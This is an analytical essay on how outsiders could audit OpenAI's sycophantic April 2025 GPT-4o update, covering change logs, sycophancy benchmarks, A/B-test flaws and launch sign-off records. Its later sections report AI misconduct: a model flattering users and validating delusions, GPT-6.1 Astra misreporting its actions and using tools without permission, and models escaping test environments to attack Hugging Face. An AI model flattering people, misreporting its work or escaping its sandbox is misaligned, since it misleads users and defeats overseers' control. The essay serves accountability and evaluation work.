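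Even the Olmo team lacked the resources to test every option. It ran separate experiments on individual datasets for the first 500 to 1,000 steps, tested new training methods mainly on mathematics, and checked the full mixture periodically. An auditor could save money with similarly short runs, but might miss a problem that develops slowly, as inappropriate agreement did in the Llama experiment described earlier.

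Repeating a run also doesn't produce exactly the same model. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which engineers control with a number called a seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes models fine-tuned with identical data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning increased harmfulness every time, so a single run would have shown the increase but not reliably how large it was.

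In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), however, five repeated fine-tunes gave very similar rates of the behaviour under study, even though each rate came from only 200 to 245 responses. None of these experiments measured how much GPT-4o would vary between runs, so an investigator would have to repeat at least some of OpenAI's runs to find out.

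In the invented example, if identical runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the surplus for A and B, which combines four runs, would have a standard deviation of 4. A surplus of 15 would still stand out from this variation, but the 2-point effect of A would not. If the standard deviation of identical runs were 4 points instead, even the surplus would be less than two standard deviations from zero, and the investigator would need to repeat the runs.

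Keeping the original seed helps in reproducing a training run. In a small reinforcement learning experiment, *LODESTAR* (2026), rerunning the same configuration with the same seed moved the average score by 0.0010, while scores from runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054. But the seed is useful only if the software also stays the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises engineers who cannot reproduce a result to suspect a changed library or script before the seed.

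For that reason, the first new run should repeat HH's complete recipe. If the resulting model isn't sycophantic, the recipe is missing something from the original run, and removing changes from the recipe would reveal little about April 2025. A repetition can succeed even with different software. Ettinger and colleagues repeated a 15-day run in six days on faster infrastructure and got similar performance. An auditor would also have to check that the new model matched HH's tone, because ordinary performance tests might miss a difference.

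### What a change log should contain

A change log for HH should first identify its parent model, the saved version from which its training began. A name alone is too vague, as with reward models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) records a hash, a code that identifies one exact version of the files, for each downloaded model. OpenAI has not said whether HH began from GG, another assistant model or the pre-trained model.

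The log should also name the version used as the baseline for each test, which may not have been the parent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic versions of ChatGPT. If engineers compared each change with GG, the baseline was already somewhat sycophantic, and a version that tested no worse could still have had the same problem.

The next items to record are the exact versions of the training code, software libraries and data, and the settings and seeds. "Fresher data" could mean recent web pages, newly written example responses or recent conversations with ChatGPT. If it included conversations with GG, the new data might have carried over some of GG's flattery, and the data change would have overlapped with the feedback change. An auditor could investigate this only if the log listed the source and collection dates of each dataset.

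Each change needs a purpose and an owner who can explain the change and answer questions about its tests. If the owner writes down the purpose before seeing the results, an auditor can compare what the team expected with what happened. This matters because a change can have the opposite of its intended effect. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of coding prompts in their preference data, coding scores fell.

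The log should list every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with its scores and the location of the saved model. It should record whether the engineers combined the changes by training, in stages, or by averaging, and give the order or proportions they used. Reward weights and scaling belong in the separate record of the reward mixture, but the log should link each run to the right version of that record.

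Records of skipped runs matter almost as much as records of completed ones. If the log has no result for A and B together, an auditor can't tell whether nobody thought of testing them, somebody decided it would cost too much, or somebody ran the test and left out the result. A short note made at the time, such as "pair not tested, no interaction expected", would help an auditor distinguish a mistaken judgement from an oversight. For the April update, such notes could show whether anyone at OpenAI had considered how the feedback signal might interact with the other changes.

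### Olmo 3 as a comparison

Records of this kind are already public for Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's post announcing the models, argues that developers should share the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency involved in making a model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in training. The release includes training and evaluation code, training logs, and data for each stage of post-training.

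An outsider can use these materials to find the stage at which a behaviour changed. For instance, the safety score of the 32-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, was 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference tuning and 89.5 after reinforcement learning. Someone investigating the fall could examine the preference data, then retrain the model without a suspicious part of it. The same comparison for HH would show whether the flattery was already present after supervised fine-tuning or appeared during reinforcement learning, where the thumbs signal had its effect. OpenAI has not released HH's intermediate checkpoints.

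The Olmo team also chose data in a similar way to OpenAI. For supervised fine-tuning of its reasoning models, the team added one dataset at a time to a base set of 100,000 examples. Each dataset generally helped on at least one benchmark, and the team included at least some of every dataset in the final mixture. This procedure could miss a harmful interaction for the reasons given above, although the team also tested whole mixtures over several rounds.

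Ettinger and colleagues published the separate results, whereas OpenAI reported only its conclusion that the changes had looked beneficial. One dataset of precise instructions raised the instruction-following score from 35.7 to 70.4 and lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. With both results, a reader can decide whether the trade-off was sensible.

The published Olmo 3 records have gaps. The team ran its dataset tests on an earlier Olmo 2 model, so the results are only indirect evidence of how each dataset affected Olmo 3. The team also used GPT-4.1 to judge some of the preference data. Outsiders can inspect the resulting examples, but they can repeat the judging only if OpenAI keeps that model available. Olmo's reinforcement learning rewards came from automatic checks and an AI judge, so the release doesn't show how a company could share millions of private user ratings. OpenAI would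 probably have to show those to an auditor confidentially.

The team's judgement is the hardest thing to reconstruct. Ettinger and colleagues designed nine candidate mixtures of preference data using "expert intuition", and selected checkpoints partly through "vibe tests" on their own questions. For one reasoning model, they averaged two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. For the chat models, they took two versions into reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and another that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test. An outsider can download the model they chose and run any test on it, but would have to ask the team why they preferred it.

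## Records of the tests before launch

According to the postmortem, OpenAI put each candidate through four kinds of check before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Reported result for the April candidate | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" | Not stated |
| Spot checks | How the model felt to experienced model designers | Felt "slightly off" to some testers | Did not in April |
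| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result published | Yes |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it | Not stated |

OpenAI treated the offline scores as a proxy for how useful a model would be. A model can improve at maths and coding while becoming more flattering, so most of these tests were unlikely to catch the problem. The personality tests had a better chance, but OpenAI has not said what they measured. If they rewarded warmth, HH might have scored well because it was sycophantic. OpenAI later conceded that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough.

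The safety evaluations were mostly designed around a user who wants something harmful, but the person who told ChatGPT about stopping their medication wasn't asking for anything forbidden. OpenAI's tests on suicide and health came closer to that case, but it hasn't said whether any of the test prompts came from a user who was happy about a dangerous decision. OpenAI also tested for other misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

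Only the spot checks picked up a problem. Their results depended on what the testers chose to try and how they described what they noticed, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

### The missing sycophancy test

OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec included a rule against it. The rule was specific enough to test. As Georgetown Law quotes it, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases an objective question, and a user who asks for a critique should get constructive feedback, as if from a "firm sounding board". An engineer could test the part about facts by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and comparing the answers.

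Researchers had been publishing sycophancy tests for years. Anthropic developed one in 2022, using questions written by language models. According to *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which compares older tests with a new one, it showed that models adopted the views users stated on factual, political and subjective questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) summarises another experiment, in which asking models only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of their answers across ten models and seven tasks. Georgetown Law lists two public datasets for testing sycophancy.

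Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts found it astounding that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although work on one was under way. The criticism seems fair, but the older sycophancy tests might not have caught HH. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that these tests mainly measured whether a model's answer or opinion moved towards the user's, and did not score flattery or advice separately. OpenAI's research on mirroring and emotional reliance was probably more relevant, but the company had not yet made it part of the launch process.

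### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

In May 2025, Cheng, Yu and colleagues introduced a broader test called ELEPHANT in *Social Sycophancy*. They defined social sycophancy as excessively protecting the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They gave 3,027 requests for personal advice to eight models, including GPT-4o, and compared the replies with human ones. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for humans, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60% for humans.

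The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts where the top comment said the poster had. The models cleared the poster in 42% of these cases on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 18% to 65%. GPT-4o commended someone who had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. These results cover GPT-4o in general and were published after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, so they can't show how much worse the April version was.

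OpenAI began publishing its own sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the most recent GPT-4o scores 0.145 on an offline test where lower is better. GPT-5's main chat model scores 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users.

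These scores show that OpenAI could build a sycophancy test and use it in an A/B trial within about three months of the postmortem. They are much weaker evidence about April, because the baseline is a later GPT-4o, not HH. The system card also does not explain what a score of 0.145 means or how many prompts the test used. A 69% reduction could be a drop from 10% to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the reward and the test results, GPT-5 may have learned to score well on that grader without improving as much as the scores suggest. Pulipaka and colleagues warn about this problem and ask developers not to train on their test.

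OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports results on a wider set of behaviours. Clinicians found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those indicating emotional reliance. Sample sizes ranged from 507 to 677, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

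OpenAI also ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the version from 15 August. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 27% does not measure compliance in ordinary use. Even so, GPT-5 had done well on OpenAI's sycophancy test in August. An auditor should not assume that a low sycophancy score means a model responds well to vulnerable users.

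More recent tests use longer conversations. For FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios, 390 of them about sycophancy, in which a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the model's replies. Failure rates for eight current models ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the time. About 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have missed nearly all of them.

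Sycophancy rates can depend more on the subject of the conversation than on the model. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 103,939 graded replies from conversations in which a user pushed a wrong answer or a personal position for three turns. With their reasoning modes off, eight models gave in on only 1.3% of well-established facts but endorsed 77.0% of personal choices. A company could therefore report a much higher or lower sycophancy rate by changing the mix of questions.

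### Where the tests disagree

Endorsing a personal choice is not always sycophantic, and researchers disagree about when it is. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the eight models they tested, and noted that it had ranked as the most sycophantic on an earlier benchmark, SycEval.

In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question and then faces an objection. Any switch between a correct and an incorrect answer counts as sycophancy, even from wrong to right. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test on 400 questions. At the strongest level of objection, GPT-4o flagged 93 cases as the grader, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40 when grading the same answers. Their own grader cleared 20 of those 40. A manual check found that the tested model had made a valid correction in nine of the 20 and kept its correct answer in the other 11.

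*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced another test, SYCON Bench, which measures how soon and how often a model changes sides in a longer conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring to 55 scenarios in which the user provides good new evidence and the model should update. The scoring registered a change of side in 25 of them.

The ELEPHANT benchmark counts emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy even when the reply goes on to disagree with the user. Pulipaka and colleagues tested it on 50 pairs of equally warm replies, one reaching a justified conclusion and the other simply endorsing the user. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged 100% of the justified replies and 96% of the flattering ones. Its measure of whether a reply accepts the user's framing did much better, flagging 10% of the justified replies and 88% of the flattering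 ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues were comparing these tests with their own. They constructed the paired replies to expose this weakness, so the figures don't show how often ELEPHANT goes wrong in practice. The underlying concern still seems right. When they instructed models to prioritise accuracy, sycophancy fell in all eight, but the models also became more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users had said about their feelings, which a developer looking only at the sycophancy score would have missed.

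Small changes in wording can also affect the results. SycEval reported that models gave in more often when the objection came before their answer than when it came after. Gupta and colleagues noticed that some of the early objections named a specific alternative answer while the corresponding later ones didn't. Naming an answer made models follow the user more often, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Once both versions named one, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five setups they tested. They used fairly small open-weight models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to GPT-4o.

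### Why an A/B test can favour a harmful model

OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users approved of the model and how they used it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows how these measures can mislead. In two studies, participants rated a sycophantic model's responses as higher quality than a less sycophantic model's, trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Exposure to sycophantic AI also made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, an effect that an A/B test of approval and usage would not measure.

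The test was also a poor check on the new reward signal, because OpenAI had trained the candidate on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help evaluate it. If users tended to reward flattery, that would have affected both the training and the evaluation. OpenAI also compared several candidates this way, and choosing the most popular one makes the problem worse if flattery adds to a model's popularity.

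OpenAI has not said how long the trial lasted. In its first post, it blamed the failure on "short-term feedback", and a short trial would have the same weakness. A user may enjoy a week of praise and, a month later, regret a decision it encouraged. Even over longer periods, whether users return each day can be a misleading measure of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT most. That doesn't prove heavy use harmed them, but it is a good reason not to treat more use as better.

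Averages can also hide severe harm to a small number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose OpenAI gave a new model to 10,000 users for a week. If the same rate applied, the expected number of people with such signs would be:

10,000 × 0.0007 = 7

Even if all seven were harmed and stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users in their group of 10,000 who returned would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If about half of the users in each group normally returned on a given day, the difference between two groups of that size would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, ten times as large as that drop. The seven might even use ChatGPT more if the model encouraged their delusions, which would count as a good result in the trial.

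Looking for the harm directly would help, but a trial of this size would still be too small. Suppose the old model responded harmfully to one in five of these users and the new one to two in five. The expected numbers would be 1.4 and 2.8 people, which are too close to tell apart reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, OpenAI would need about 170,000 users in each group. With 500 million weekly users, it could run a trial that large, but that would expose many more people to the worse model.

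Finding the affected users is difficult too. If an automated detector wrongly flagged 1% of the other users, it would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the seven real cases, and someone would have to read the flagged conversations. In spring 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The 0.07% figure is an uncertain estimate from a later period and counts possible signs, not diagnoses, so the rate in OpenAI's trial could have been higher or lower. But at that rate, a problem affecting seven people in a trial of 10,000 would affect about 350,000 of 500 million weekly users. Offline tests are better suited to rare problems like this, because engineers can write hundreds of simulated conversations with vulnerable users without waiting for such users to appear in a trial or putting anyone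 at risk.

### What a test record should contain

OpenAI's statement that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" cannot be audited because it doesn't include a test name, score, comparison or pass mark. Almost any set of results would fit it. "Generally" also allows for some bad results, one of which could have warned OpenAI about the model's sycophancy.

An auditor could check a specific statement against OpenAI's files. For instance, OpenAI might say (this example is invented), "The updated model scored at least as high as the previous one on nine of our eleven behaviour tests, and we set that as the requirement on 1 April". If the files showed only seven such results, or a requirement written after the launch, the auditor would know that the statement was false.

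A useful test record would start by listing each of the company's stated rules for the model, along with the tests the company ran for that rule or a note that it ran none. For the April update, the entry for the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy would have shown no tests. The list wouldn't show whether the tests were good, but it would make a missing test hard to overlook before launch or deny afterwards.

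The record should include the raw outputs (every prompt, reply and grade) and the grader's version and instructions. An auditor needs these because, as the SycEval replication showed, changing only the grader can cut the number of failures by more than half. Raw outputs also let an auditor apply a new test to an old model without running it. If OpenAI kept HH's replies to its chat and personality prompts, an auditor could grade them for sycophancy today.

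The record should also include the system prompt. In the FIGS experiments, an instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% without retraining. If OpenAI tested HH with one system prompt and launched it with another, the test results might poorly predict the behaviour users saw.

Any responses excluded from a test need an explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which applies ELEPHANT to every released checkpoint from three training pipelines, reports leaving out 159 empty responses. It also gives separate results for responses that were coherent and relevant. These details let a reader judge whether the exclusions could have changed the result.

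The company should define its metrics and pass marks in a dated document before it sees any results. Otherwise someone can choose whichever metric makes the new model look best. If a trial tracked 20 unrelated metrics and the new model had no real effect on any of them, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level. OpenAI ran A/B tests that covered thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, but it has not said which of these it had agreed to rely on or what result would have stopped the launch.

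For each A/B test, the record should give the number of users in each group, how the company selected them and how long the trial lasted. OpenAI has said only that a "small number" of users tried the model. An auditor could use the actual figures to calculate which harms the trial could have detected. A trial of 10,000 users that found no increase in severe distress would be almost no evidence that the model was safe for people at risk.

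An average can hide problems in subgroups. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. Claude's replies were sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. For HH, an auditor would want separate results for personal advice, the heaviest users, and people with memory switched on, since OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company should choose the groups in advance, because some small groups will look unusual by chance.

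Finally, the record should preserve the testers' notes in their own words and the instructions they received, because the published accounts of what they noticed are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe HH as too eager to prolong conversations and validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the Model Behavior team, which ran the spot check, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

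OpenAI may have meant that nobody raised sycophancy through a formal process, or that it had not asked the testers to look for it. The newspaper does not report when the channel began. If messages in the channel from before 25 April described excessive validation, OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the launch, even if they did not call it sycophancy. OpenAI's account would be easier to believe if the channel began after users complained.

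## Records of the decision to launch

Whatever the date of the Slack channel, OpenAI has acknowledged that it knew of some testers' doubts when it approved HH. In the postmortem, it wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It has not said who decided, exactly what the testers had told them, or whether anyone replied.

### Two accounts of the testers' doubts

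OpenAI said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. It also said that testers raised "flags", so its claim seems to be only that none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Its staff therefore knew about the general risk and that something about HH seemed wrong, but by the company's account, nobody explicitly connected the two during hands-on testing.

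The newspaper's account is also ambiguous. The comment that HH felt off, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute to a member of the Model Behavior team, is as vague as OpenAI's wording. They give no separate source for their more specific description of HH's excessive validation. A tester may have written it before the launch, or someone may have said it in an interview months later. The reporters mention the Slack channel earlier in the article than the launch decision, which suggests that the channel came first, but they don't say so.

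Other outlets left out some of this uncertainty when they retold the story. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team "warned against the release". The Times article makes a weaker claim, because telling colleagues that a model feels off is different from recommending against its launch.

The team could have opened the channel as early as March, since GG was already sycophantic. The channel would then be part of the general discussions OpenAI mentions, and the testers might still have reported nothing specific about HH. The two accounts seriously conflict only if the channel contained pre-launch messages about HH's replies.

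The accounts also emphasise different results from the A/B test. OpenAI stressed that users liked HH, while the Times also mentioned how often they returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the return rate had become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. A company spokesperson told them that OpenAI tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. An auditor would still want to know which result led to the launch, because a manager who relied on users' ratings may have misjudged what was good for them, while one who relied on the return rate may have been pursuing growth.

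### An unnoticed fault or an accepted one

Slack keeps each channel's creation date, so OpenAI could probably settle the order of events in minutes. To learn what the testers thought, an auditor would need the channel's messages, including edited or deleted ones, and the notes or review forms from the spot check. To learn what the decision-makers knew, the auditor would need the minutes of the launch meeting, the slides or messages people saw there, and the approval. The most useful document would probably be the spot-check summary that reached the decision-makers, because a specific complaint can become "slightly off" as people summarize it for their managers.

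What OpenAI needed to fix depends on whether testers recognised the flattery and what they told the decision-makers. If no tester had recognised it, the company mainly needed better tests. If testers had recognised it but managers heard only that the tone was odd, it needed a better way to pass on warnings. If the decision-makers had read a clear warning about excessive validation and launched anyway, a sycophancy test might only have given them another warning to overrule. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main takeaway was an urgent need for sycophancy tests, which makes more sense if nobody had recognised the fault than if managers had accepted it.

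Based on the published evidence, the decision-makers most likely knew about the testers' unease only in vague terms. The Model Behavior employee who spoke to the Times had little reason to play down the team's warning, yet the reporters paraphrase this person as saying only that the team said HH felt off. This inference is weak because it rests on a short paraphrase, and one clear message in the files could overturn it.

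Someone could have warned clearly about flattery without mentioning danger. A manager could accept that a model would be irritating without imagining that it would congratulate someone for stopping their medication. An auditor should therefore check what harm the decision-makers expected, as well as whether anyone used the word "sycophancy".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this had put the new behaviour "on our radar". The emails concerned earlier versions, so they are not evidence about HH itself. But anyone who had read them before approving HH already had a reason to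 take a complaint about excessive validation seriously.

### The contents of a sign-off

The testers may not have had a formal way to object. Ten days before the launch, OpenAI published a new version of its main process for severe risks, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and required safeguards before OpenAI deployed any covered system that reached its "High" level. It left persuasion to other policies, including the Model Spec. Flattery was not a tracked category, so a tester worried about it could not cite a threshold in the framework. OpenAI later admitted that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized". If the testers had no formal way to object, the absence of an explicit flag is weak evidence that they missed the problem.

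A launch sign-off would have recorded their objection and required someone to answer it. The table compares what is public about the April launch with what a good sign-off would add.

| Item | Public information about the April launch | What the sign-off should add |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | No name, though Turley oversaw the update | Name, role and date of approval |
| Evidence shown | Tests and user reactions looked good | The exact results and testers' notes that the decision-maker saw |
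| Blocking criteria | Safety evaluations could block a launch | Every result that would stop the launch, set before testing |
| Dissent and reply | Some testers thought the model felt "slightly off" | Each objection in the tester's own words, with a written answer |
| Reasons | Trial users responded well | Why that outweighed the testers' doubts |
| Conditions for withdrawal | None | Measurements, limits and the person who can act on them |

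The evidence should include a saved copy of the results. A link to a live dashboard isn't enough, because the figures may change after the meeting.

The reply to dissent is probably the most revealing item. Suppose a tester had written that HH praised almost every plan she gave it. A good reply would describe a check of the complaint itself, such as giving 50 weak plans to both HH and GG and counting how many each model endorsed. Replying that the A/B test looked great would be a poor answer, because users might well prefer a model that praised all their plans.

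Some invented numbers show why the A/B result was a poor reason to dismiss the testers. Suppose a manager thought, after hearing from them, that there was a 30% chance of a serious flattery problem. Suppose also that a flattering model had an 80% chance of doing well in the A/B test, and a sound one had a 60% chance. After a good result, the manager should put the chance of a problem at:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 36%

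The good result should have made the manager slightly more worried about flattery. It could still have been a reason to launch if it also showed benefits that outweighed the risk, but the sign-off would need to include that argument.

Setting conditions for withdrawal before launch matters because people find it harder to agree on a limit once a product is live and complaints are arriving. OpenAI wrote that it spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage, user feedback and internal signals. It has not published any limits set beforehand. A sign-off might have included a rule like this invented one: "Return to GG if reviewers find sycophancy in more than 5% of a daily sample of 1,000 conversations. The manager on duty can order this alone."

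### How NASA records dissent

NASA's procedures for spaceflight projects show how an organisation can document approval and dissent together. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. When time permits, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and send the document to the next level of management. The manager's decision goes back to the dissenter and becomes part of the project's record. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

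In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" at the readiness review for the space shuttle Discovery. They worried that foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, then head of NASA, approved the launch anyway. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle couldn't safely return. Discovery landed safely in July, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. The documents show who objected, what risk they saw and who accepted it.

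Copying the whole process would be excessive for a chatbot update, which a company can reverse in about a day. But OpenAI had released only five major GPT-4o updates in roughly a year, so it could easily have written a page of objections and answers for each one. The harder problem is that employees may be reluctant to put their doubts in writing.

### OpenAI's promises after the rollback

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch". It said its safety review would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have been enough to stop HH in April.

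OpenAI did not promise to publish the approvals or name the people who give them, so it could keep or drop its promise without outsiders being able to tell. The sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card show that the company built the test it had promised, but not that a bad score would have stopped the launch.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The people approving updates therefore still had a reason to favour models that kept users coming back, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored its new rule.

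More direct evidence about dissent comes from emails described in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). In them, two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

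The reporters saw the emails, so this evidence is stronger than the interviews about the Slack channel. The emails contain an objection, a reply and a reason, all of which are missing from the public account of April 2025. They don't show that OpenAI broke its 2025 promise, because they concerned security during testing, not a model's personality at launch. They do suggest that a release schedule could still take priority over a written warning.

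David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a similar complaint when he left the company. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued in October 2026 that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. His job gave him a good view of the process, but he criticized it in general terms and didn't identify a launch that OpenAI should have blocked. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

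### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. The release had been planned for October, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model misreported its own actions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. The model had improved on "laziness", or slacking off when a task gets hard, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against restraint.

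The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits part of the 2025 promise, since OpenAI had said deception could block a launch. Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, whereas HH's tests had generally looked good and the warning came from testers. The decision is therefore good evidence that poor results on behaviour tests can stop a launch, but much weaker evidence that testers' doubts can stop one when the test results look good.

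The timing also makes the case hard to generalise from. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack and had just paused training of its most capable models after another incident. It might have launched the same model under less scrutiny. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If so, OpenAI should have records of other candidates it rejected for their behaviour, which would be better evidence of a settled practice than one well-publicised case.

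An incident in July 2026 is closer to the April problem in one respect. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Experience with the model outweighed the earlier tests, but employees were already using it, so the company was responding to failures rather than acting on a doubt before release.

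Outsiders can see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October as planned. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time. The public explanation comes from OpenAI, mostly through Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. To confirm this explanation, an auditor would need the test scores for both models, the passing threshold GPT-6.1 Astra missed, the date OpenAI set it, and the record of who made the decision.

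### The safety-case proposal

On the day that news of the shelving broke, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

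Several of the guidelines resemble items in the launch sign-off described above. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Those responsible for the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

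The guidelines also provide for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people describe in advance how a project might fail. thezvi welcomed the multiple vetoes but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have them too, so that one level of management would not hold all the power. That criticism is relevant to April 2025, when the people with doubts were testers. The proposed guidelines would let them record an objection, but a senior manager would still have to act on it.

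The guidelines probably would not have covered HH. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI did train HH with reinforcement learning, but a personality update to an existing model might not count as a frontier run, and the decision to release it would fall outside the guidelines in any case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from 2026, concerns catastrophic and systemic risks, so it probably wouldn't have covered a flattering update either.

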